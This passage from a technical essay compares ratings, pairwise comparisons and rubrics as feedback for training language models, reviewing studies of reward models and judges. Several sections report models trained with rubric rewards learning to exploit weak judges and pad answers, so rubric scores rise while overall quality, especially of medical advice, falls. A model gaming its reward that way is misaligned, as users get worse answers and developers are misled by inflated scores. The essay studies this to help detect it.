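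The developer should also optimize equally hard in both cases, for instance by picking the best of 64 responses each time. They should repeat the training several times per format, because two models trained on the same feedback differ a little by chance, and judging responses to more prompts can't show how large that difference is.

### Sensitivity and home advantage

Let $G_{t,f}$ be the gain over the baseline when a model is trained on format $t$ and judged in format $f$, with R for ratings and C for comparisons. $G_{t,f}$ is the retained gain when $t$ and $f$ differ, so a comparison-trained model's retained gain is $G_{C,R}$. The table gives two invented sets of results, in percentage points.

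| Model | Case 1: ratings | Case 1: comparisons | Case 2: ratings | Case 2: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Trained on comparisons | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The comparison-trained model has the same gains in both cases. In case 1 the rating-trained model also gains twice as much in comparisons, so comparisons are more sensitive for every model, and there is no sign that either model exploited its own format. In case 2 each format favors the model trained on it, which is a home advantage. The interaction between training format and test format separates the two cases:

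$$I = (G_{C,C} - G_{R,C}) - (G_{C,R} - G_{R,R})$$

The formula gives 0 in case 1 and 8 in case 2. The baseline's win rate cancels out, but the developer still needs the baseline to know whether either model improved.

An interaction can also appear without any home advantage. Suppose that $G_{t,f} = s_f T_t + A_{t,f}$, where $T_t$ is the part of the improvement that shows up in every format (real quality plus shared evaluator bias), $s_f$ is the sensitivity of the test format, and $A_{t,f}$ is a home advantage that is zero unless $t$ and $f$ are the same. Then

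$$I = A_{C,C} + A_{R,R} + (s_C - s_R)(T_C - T_R)$$

The last term is positive if comparisons are more sensitive and the comparison-trained model is better overall. For example, if the rating-trained model gains 4 points in ratings and 8 in comparisons, and the comparison-trained model gains 6 and 12, the interaction is 2 even though neither model has a home advantage. A developer can recognize this case because both models' gains double in comparisons. A difference in sensitivity can't change which model scores higher, so if each model wins in its own format by more than chance would explain, at least one of them has a home advantage.

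A useful control is a model that learned from neither set of feedback but is known to be better than the baseline, such as a larger model from the same family. If the control gains 10 points in comparisons and 6 in ratings, a comparison-trained model that gains 10 points in comparisons should also gain about 6 in ratings. A gain of only 3 in ratings would be half of what was expected.

Comparisons may be more sensitive because they are less noisy, as they were when experts judged paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. But a format can also be more sensitive to irrelevant features. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone swayed language-model judges more in comparisons. If training on both formats makes models more assertive, both models gain extra points in comparisons and the interaction stays at zero. The crossed experiment therefore can't detect an artifact that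 both kinds of training produce, and it can't detect shared evaluator bias either.

### Predicting a win rate from a rating gain

The developer can also compare the new model's answers directly with the old one's. If the new model's ratings are higher, its answers should win more than half of these comparisons, and the developer can calculate the expected win rate from the ratings.

Suppose the old model's ratings follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the new model's follow one with mean $\mu + \delta$ and the same standard deviation. If the ratings of two answers to the same prompt are independent, their difference is normal with mean $\delta$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. The new model wins when the difference is above zero, so

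$$\text{Win rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d = \delta/\sigma$ is the gain in standard deviations. A gain of 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.2 gives $d = 0.33$ and a predicted win rate of about 59%.

The independence assumption usually makes this prediction too low. Harder prompts lower both models' ratings. If the two ratings for a prompt have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference shrinks to $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the predicted win rate for the same 0.4-point gain is 63%.

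Ratings can also miss improvements at the top of the scale. The human annotators in the study by Bansal and colleagues gave a large share of responses the maximum rating of 7. If an old answer already has a 7, a better one can't get a higher rating, but it can still win the comparison. So a win rate above the prediction isn't necessarily an artifact of comparisons.

The formula also assumes that both formats measure the same thing with equal noise. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which each item has one hidden value but the noise can differ between ratings and comparisons. The paper cites a 2020 study where such a model fit human judgments well.

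Suppose the prediction is 59% and the new model wins only 52% of the comparisons. With 553 prompts, the gap has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, including the uncertainty in both numbers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Noisier comparisons are also a poor explanation. Extra noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the rating scale would lower the prediction only to 58%. Lowering it to 52% would take a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, which is wider than the whole scale.

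More likely, the average gain comes from a few prompts. If the new model improves by 4 points on 10% of prompts and doesn't change on the rest, its average rating rises by 0.4. It then wins nearly all of the improved 10% and half of the others, for a win rate of about 55%. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a more extreme example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. One model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units, while another makes small improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons even though the first is much more valuable. The formats disagree in such cases because the average rating depends on the size of each improvement and the win rate doesn't.

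The developer can rule out this explanation by calculating the predicted win rate from the ratings of each pair of answers, counting equal ratings as half a win, instead of from the averages. This also accounts for the shape of the rating distribution and the correlation between ratings. If the win rate in the comparisons is still well below the prediction, people probably give higher ratings for something they don't value when they see both answers, and a model trained on ratings may have learned to produce it.

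### The experiment of 2023

Bansal and colleagues ran the crossed experiment with models that are now far out of date. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons of the same responses, both starting from Alpaca-7B. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts from four public sets of user requests. The reference responses came from OpenAI's DaVinci-003. People judged the answers in both formats, with one worker per rating or comparison.

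In comparisons with DaVinci-003, ordinary Alpaca responses had a win rate of 33.9%. Responses picked by the rating-trained system had a win rate of 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained system had one of 45.1%. The table shows the gains over ordinary responses in percentage points.

| System | Judged by ratings | Judged by comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.0 | 5.3 |
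| Trained on comparisons | 4.3 | 11.2 |

The rating-trained system kept its whole gain when the format changed. The comparison-trained system kept 4.3 of its 11.2 points, or 38%. Bansal and colleagues concluded that each format favors the system trained on it, which they call evaluation inconsistency. The interaction is

$$I = (11.2 - 5.3) - (4.3 - 5.0) = 5.9 + 0.7 = 6.6$$

With 553 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/553}$, or 2.1 points. If the errors in the four win rates are independent, the standard error of the interaction is at most twice that, about 4.3. The interaction is then about 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 14.9, so the true value could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Ties would lower the standard error because each counts as half a point, which reduces the variance of the win rate. If 30% of the judgments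 were ties, the standard error of the interaction would be about 3.5.

Pairing the results by prompt would probably reduce the standard error, while leaving the estimate at 6.6. One would calculate the interaction from each prompt's four scores, average the 553 results, and use their spread to find the standard error. When DaVinci-003 gives an excellent answer to a prompt, both systems tend to lose, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes this shared effect. If the two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.3 within each format, the standard error would fall from 4.3 to 3.6. It would fall further if answers that win in one format also tend to win in the other. Pairing doesn't account for the habits of individual workers, which can affect many prompts at once.

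Nearly all of the interaction comes from the comparison column, where the two systems were 5.9 points apart. In ratings they were only 0.7 points apart, far less than the standard error, so there is no good evidence that their order reversed. The comparison-trained system may have learned something that matters only when people see two answers together. A simpler possibility is that it is somewhat better overall and ratings are too insensitive to show it. However, the rating-trained system gained almost as much in ratings as in comparisons, which is evidence against a large difference in sensitivity.

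GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the feedback for training and people made the final judgments, so preferences unique to GPT-3.5-Turbo could not help either system. If each system really does better when judged in the format it was trained on, people and GPT-3.5-Turbo must respond similarly to the change of format.

### Repetitions with GPT-3.5 as the judge

Bansal and colleagues repeated the test in several ways, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In one repetition, they used each of the two reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each of about 5,000 prompts, then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the picked responses. The fine-tuned model wrote a single answer to each of the 553 test prompts.

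In another repetition, they went back to picking the best of 64 but built the reward models from RoBERTa-Large, a language model with a different design. They didn't list a baseline for this test, so the gains below use the one from the fine-tuning test, which had the same prompts and judge.

| Test | Trained on ratings: ratings / comparisons | Trained on comparisons: ratings / comparisons | Interaction |
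|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, human judges | 5.0 / 5.3 | 4.3 / 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuned Alpaca, GPT-3.5 as judge | 2.1 / 5.1 | 1.1 / 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Best of 64 with RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 as judge | 5.8 / 7.0 | 0.1 / 10.4 | 9.1 |

Both fine-tuned models gained several points more in comparisons than in ratings, as they would if comparisons were more sensitive, and the interaction of 2.3 is well within the margin of error. With RoBERTa, the comparison-trained system gained 10.4 points in comparisons and almost nothing in ratings, while the rating-trained system did well in both. A difference in sensitivity can't explain that pattern, and the interaction is about twice its standard error.

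The two kinds of reward model also used different loss functions, which might have caused the difference. To check this, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences and trained another RoBERTa model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. This meant dropping the 57% of pairs with equal ratings. The new model still beat the comparison-trained system when judged by ratings, 46% to 42%, and still lost when judged by comparisons, 45% to 47.3%. The interaction was 6.3 percentage points, so most of the effect seems to come from the judgments rather than the loss function.

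These interactions all have the same sign, which is more convincing than the human result alone, but they are far from independent. They share the test prompts and the training feedback, and the last two also share the results of the comparison-trained system. In addition, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers that its own feedback had helped to select. A reward model could have learned peculiarities of GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings or comparisons that no human reader would care about, and answers selected for them would then have scored higher in the test.

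### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses at Nvidia

The Nvidia dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is better suited to a crossed experiment because trained human annotators gave both kinds of feedback. Wang and colleagues tested the reward models they trained on it with RewardBench, which measures whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so their results fill only the comparison column of the table. The reward model trained on ratings did no worse on this test than those trained on comparisons.

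Training on all five attributes gave 92.4% accuracy, slightly below the 93.0% for helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues combined the five scores into one reward using the weights they found to work best on RewardBench itself. In a crossed experiment, the developer would have to fix the weights beforehand, because choosing them to predict comparisons inflates the agreement between attribute scores and comparisons.

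Wang and colleagues came closest to the full design in a side experiment. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and no separate reward model. One copy was trained on the annotators' comparisons and the other on pairs derived from their helpfulness ratings. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo then judged both, scoring single answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench and comparing each answer with one from a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

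| Model | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Trained on converted ratings | 8.61 | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |

Both models gained about 0.4 points on MT-Bench, so a developer who looked only at those scores would call both a success. But on the two comparison tests, the model trained on ratings did worse than before training, by 5.5 points on one and 8.0 on the other. It also trailed the comparison-trained model by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a gap of more than three standard errors.

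This is weaker evidence than it first seems of a gain that didn't carry over, because the tests differ in more than format. MT-Bench spreads its questions over eight categories, while more than half of Arena-Hard is about coding, and a model can improve at one and get worse at the other. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, which makes any gain on it look larger. The model trained on comparisons also got worse on Arena-Hard, even though that test's format should have suited it. A proper test would have the judge both score and compare answers to the same prompts.

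Wang and colleagues ultimately recommended a model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model that combined ratings and comparisons. It improved in both formats, scoring 8.98 on MT-Bench, 57.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 85.0% on Arena-Hard. Its scores hardly changed on a general-knowledge test (82.2% before training and 82.4% after) and a set of math problems (91.6% before and 90.9% after). So a model can improve a lot in both formats while its knowledge stays about the same.

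### Early cases and recent repetitions

Some of the best-known early work filled in one row of the table. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained models on comparisons of summaries, then had people compare the results and rate them on seven-point scales for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from rankings of responses, and its evaluators also gave both preferences and ratings from 1 to 7. In both projects, ratings improved too, which is good evidence that the models hadn't only learned to win comparisons. But neither project trained a matching model on ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether testing with comparisons favored models trained on comparisons.

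No study published by late 2026 appears to have repeated the full crossed experiment with current language models, though researchers still compare formats for training. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that training on pairs did better than training on single scores in studies of mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but that neither did consistently better in a 2017 study of Atari games. Studies like these compare formats on one chosen measure, so they can't reveal a home advantage, which requires at least two measures to detect.

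Whitfill and Slocum ran the closest replication. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, only on which response was better in each pair, and another copy on the amounts. On new pairs, the first model favored the better response 51.1% of the time and the second 51.6%. When each pair was weighted by the amount people would pay, the scores were 52.8% and 56.7%. The lead of the model trained on amounts was therefore 3.4 points larger on the measure that matched its training.

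Whitfill and Slocum wanted this advantage, since they argue that a model should concentrate on the improvements people value most. But on pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on amounts did worse, with 55.6% against 66.7%. The results table has no untrained baseline or standard errors, so we can't calculate a retained gain from it or tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

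A recent experiment with images came close to this design but did not include the measurements. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one reward model on five-point ratings of images and another on comparisons, and used each to train an image generator. They report that the ratings led to better texture and fewer visual flaws, but support this only with example pictures. The instructions also differed between the two formats. Annotators making comparisons had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, while those giving ratings scored only quality and realism.

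Xu and colleagues' finished system, which used rating-style rewards, provides one example of a gain that carried over to comparisons. In public rankings based on comparisons, it scored 78 Elo points above its starting model for image generation and 93 points above it for image editing. Under the standard Elo formula, those gaps give it an expected win rate of about 61% and 63% in direct comparisons with that model. Xu and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the rating-style rewards.

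Repeating the 2023 experiment with a current model would not be very expensive. If the true interaction is 6.6 points and the errors are independent, about 1,800 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting it. With one judgment per answer in each format, this would require about 12,600 judgments, including those for the baseline and reference answers. Pairing the results by prompt would probably reduce that number.

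## When gains on a rubric disappear in an overall comparison

Developers now often use rubrics as the training reward for open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice. Sometimes the trained model scores much higher on the rubric, but judges that compare the answers overall, without seeing the rubric, prefer the original model, so the retained gain is negative.

When a gain on a rubric disappears in an overall comparison, the training judge may have made mistakes that the model learned to exploit, or the rubric may leave out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, separated these explanations with two controlled comparisons. They first kept the rubric and the answers but replaced the training judge with better judges. Any part of the gain that disappears at this step depended on the training judge's mistakes. They then kept the better judges and removed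 the rubric. If the preference changes at this step, the rubric is the cause.

Suppose a model's rubric score rises from 40 to 70 according to the training judge, but only from 40 to 60 according to better judges. Ten of the 30 points came from the training judge's mistakes. The other 20 are real gains on the rubric, but if the better judges prefer the old answers when they don't have the rubric, those gains didn't make the answers better overall in their judgment.

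### The same rubric with a different judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a dataset of machine-generated rubrics. In each domain, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The better judges were a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the original model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

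Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated how many of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits it, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members find that the answer doesn't meet it. If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

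With the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same climb with the weak judge.

Part of the climb may be mechanical, because a judge that makes random mistakes will always newly credit some criteria by accident, and those accidents make up a larger share of the new credit once real progress slows. The panel's scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. So the model improved on the rubric at first, but the later gains in the weak judge's scores were mostly the judge's mistakes.

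The 15% to 21% exploitation that remained under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because some of it may be disagreement between equally good judges. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these judges with medical and science experts, the strong training judge and the panel members all scored about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained newer Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health prompts with physician-written rubrics. For the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

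The growth of such a gap is more informative than its size, which may only reflect that one judge is stricter. A judge that is always 10 points too generous raises every score by 10 points, which can't make one curve fall while the other rises. But a judge's bias can matter more as training goes on. If the stronger judge unfairly penalizes long answers and the answers keep getting longer, its scores will fall even if quality doesn't. A growing gap therefore shows that at least one judge's errors are changing, but it doesn't show which judge's.

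As a remedy, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. Late in training on science prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% under the stronger judge with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% with none dropped. The training reward was about 95% in both cases, so it could not have shown which model was better. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

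### The same judges without the rubric

For the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts, with and without the rubric. They used the model trained with the strong judge, which should have made few mistakes for the model to exploit. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

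The panel could give a tie in either format. On the 432 prompts where neither format produced one, the majority verdicts were as follows.

| | Without the rubric: original better | Without the rubric: trained better |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric: original better | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric: trained better | 304 | 69 |

The rubric and the overall comparison agreed on only 28% of prompts. The rubric favored the trained model on 304 of the 312 prompts where they disagreed, so the disagreement is not just noise. Cohen's kappa is about 0.02, so knowing the rubric verdict on a prompt barely helps predict the overall one.

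The panel also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five properties and on overall quality, again without the rubric. The last column shows the results for HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics were not used in training.

| Property | Original model | Change after training | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
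| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three panel members scored the trained model higher on completeness and lower overall. The other training runs showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's overall quality scores fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak training judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The stronger judge made the declines much smaller, but even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

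Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance could have distorted any of these figures. Later experiments make chance an unlikely explanation for the medical result. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model on the same medical prompts with a different judge, and the trained model won 3.1% of comparisons with the original. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports three training runs on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. After training, two judges without a rubric preferred the original model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs.

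### Why the rubric and the overall verdict disagree

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria into two main types. Presence-based criteria, which carried 90.2% of the weight, reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria, which carried 8.6%, reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. The imbalance is natural, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

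During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The proposed explanation is that adding material earns the model reward but also creates more chances for error.

To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading because hard prompts lead to both low rubric scores and many errors. As the model met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to become longer (correlation of 0.53) and contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Absence-based criteria had no such relationship with length.

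These correlations fit the mechanism but don't prove it, since length, coverage and errors could all rise during training for separate reasons. Experiments that change the answers or the reward are better evidence. In one that needed no training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while paraphrasing the answer raised it by about 1. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. An answer that omits the key advice but names one more relevant item can therefore earn a higher reward.

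Ryu and colleagues changed the reward during training. They split each answer into sentences and had a judge decide which ones were both necessary and correct. The share that passed is the answer's precision $P$, and the share of the rubric that the answer covers, by weight, is its recall $R$. In the simplest version, the reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, although their average is 0.5, so adding material can't make up for poor precision. With this reward, the model won 68.0% of medical comparisons with the original, up from 3.1%. Its rubric coverage was 32.5%, compared with 35.7% under the ordinary reward and 22.6% before training. Its answers were less than half as long as those under the ordinary reward.

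This supports the idea that the ordinary reward caused the problem, but the missing criteria are only part of that problem. Ryu and colleagues also added two general criteria to every rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, and the model still won only 4.3% of comparisons. When they gave more weight to the absence-based criteria, it won 8.5%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the loss in quality to compensation, which adding up separate scores makes possible. It measured quality with a separate set of physician-written criteria, on which the original model scored 54.1 and the rubric-trained model 26.0. When the training judge read the same criteria as a whole and gave one score, the result was 36.7, a recovery of about 38% of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone is a poor explanation for the loss on that measure.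 Most of the loss remained even when the scores weren't added up, so flaws that the criteria don't mention could account for much of it.

A developer can look for such trade-offs by scoring parts of the rubric separately. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of a rubric score fell systematically while the total rose.

### Whether the judges without a rubric are right

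The judges without a rubric in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues still had detailed instructions, which disfavored long answers. Under these instructions, conciseness was one of the five properties, and an answer that listed many items and got several wrong should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. A developer who wants thorough answers could reasonably give different instructions.

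The score for factual correctness depended on the *number* of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. Suppose one claim in ten is false. An answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 28 claims has about three errors and gets a 3, even though its claims are just as reliable. This may be close to what happened, because the correlation between presence-based criteria and the *share* of false claims was about zero. More false statements in medical advice are still a problem, but the lower score doesn't show that the model became less knowledgeable.

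The judge's instructions can greatly change the result. Ryu and colleagues judged some of their models twice, first with the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues and then with a set from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). The second set lists depth and level of detail as things to consider, though it also instructs the judge to ignore length. One model won 20.7% of comparisons with the original model under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Ryu and colleagues left models trained with the ordinary rubric reward out of the second test, so we don't know whether the reversal in medicine would still occur under those instructions.

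Judges can disagree just as sharply. For the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. At least one must be judging the quality of those answers poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts only on whether answers met individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall, and they acknowledge that the panel and the training judges may share some errors.

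The HealthBench results make the reversal look less general. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when it had the rubric and the original model on 57% when it didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria have 22.5% of the weight. This balance can't explain the smaller drop in overall quality, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges who scored overall quality never saw them. A likelier reason is that the model padded its answers less on these prompts, making them 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub prompts.

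HealthBench also provides some evidence of real learning. The trained model's score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.21 to 0.32, so it had learned to cover points that doctors consider important and not just those in its training rubrics. But like the training rubrics, the physicians' rubrics mostly check whether an answer includes certain points, which favors longer answers.

I think the medical answers probably got worse for most readers. The best evidence is the fall from 54.1 to 26.0 on the separate criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, because physicians chose those criteria, although a language model applied them. In one case, a user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. The evidence on the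 science answers is too contradictory to tell whether they got worse.

### Cases where the gain carried over

Rezaei and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics and found improvements in overall comparisons. They also developed OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, another model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version and writes criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover. For instance, if a rubric only requires a chemistry answer to mention that limewater turns milky, an answer can add an irrelevant fact about solubility and still get full marks. A new criterion can penalize the irrelevant fact.

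The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The middle column adjusts for length by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| 1-to-10 ratings from a language model | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
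| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

With fixed rubrics, the gain on AlpacaEval was 16.4 points before adjusting for answer length and −0.2 after. The model trained on ratings shows the same pattern, so its apparent success in a second format may have come entirely from longer answers. OnlineRubrics still had a gain of 2 to 3 points after the adjustment, which is close to the margin of error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and it gained about 6 points on Arena-Hard. The adjustment may be too severe, since some answers are better because they are longer.

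So these results conflict less with the medical ones than they seem to. In both cases the answers probably became longer and more detailed, and the judges' instructions determined whether that counted for or against them. When Ryu and colleagues applied OnlineRubrics to the RubricHub medical prompts and judged the answers under the stricter instructions, the trained model won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original.

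The type of request also matters. Rezaei and colleagues tested general requests, for which users may welcome detail. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training made medical answers worse, but both judges preferred the trained model in nearly every comparison on writing tasks and in most comparisons on dialogue.

The studies also differ in the amount of training. Rezaei and colleagues made three passes through at most 3,364 prompts, while Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through 12,519. Stopping early might avoid some of the damage, as the peak at step 240 in *Rubric Dropout* suggests, but it isn't reliable protection. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model's score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, after about 3,200 prompts.

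A gain on a rubric can also carry over to an overall comparison because the model can't pad its answers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite questions as search queries. A separate search system found passages, and another model, which didn't change during training, wrote a concise answer from them. The reward combined how well the search worked with a score on a four-item rubric based on experts' judgments of about 100 rewrites.

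Two judges that never saw the rubric then scored the final answers from 1 to 10, using the correct answer as a reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.743 after training on search results alone and about 0.755 after training that included the rubric. The gain is small, but both judges found it at every rubric weight tested. The baseline was also a trained model, so these scores don't show how much the answers improved from before any training. In the search results, the top three passages contained an answer for 71.9% of questions with no rewriting, 71.9% after training on search results alone and 74.0% with the best rubric setting.

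Gains can also carry over from comparisons to a rubric. Ryu and colleagues trained one medical model on a judge's overall comparisons, so their study is a small crossed experiment on an older model, with rubrics in place of ratings.

| Model | Rubric coverage | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6% | – |
| Trained on the rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Trained on comparisons | 27.5% | 65.4% |

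Each trained model did better in the format it was trained on, so at least one gained an advantage from being tested in that format. But the model trained on comparisons improved in both formats, while the one trained on the rubric improved only on the rubric. Part of this difference comes from the instructions for the training comparisons, which resembled the final judge's because they used coverage, necessity and correctness as criteria.

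## Testing whether the formats distinguish quality from other attributes

Ratings and comparisons can agree because both measure accuracy, or because both measure length, confident tone, or how much evaluators like an answer in general. To find out which, a developer has to measure some of the other attributes too and check whether scores for accuracy behave differently from scores for tone or length.

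Campbell and Fiske held that a new test must not correlate too highly with tests of other traits, because anyone who proposes a new trait already has in mind how it differs from known ones. Their classic example was a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of mental alertness, so there was no sign that it measured a separate ability. An accuracy score could fail in the same way if it mostly measured general liking.

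### Building the matrix

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between scores for several attributes ("traits"), each measured by several methods. The smallest has two attributes and two methods. Suppose evaluators judge 300 responses for accuracy and for confident tone. They first rate both attributes from 1 to 7, and later compare many pairs of responses, choosing the more accurate one and the more confident one in each. A Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into scores, so every response has four scores. The developer correlates each score with the other three and puts each score's reliability in brackets on the diagonal.

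| | Accuracy, ratings | Tone, ratings | Accuracy, comparisons | Tone, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ratings | (0.80) | | | |
| Tone, ratings | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Accuracy, comparisons | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.70) | |
| Tone, comparisons | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.57 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, listed in the next table. The first tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity.

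| Requirement | Result for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores for the same attribute agree across formats | Pass (0.55) |
| They agree more than scores for different attributes in different formats | Narrow pass (0.55 against 0.48 and 0.50) |
| They agree more than scores for different attributes in the same format | Fail (0.55 against 0.65 and 0.57) |
| The attributes relate to one another in the same pattern in every format | Needs at least three attributes |

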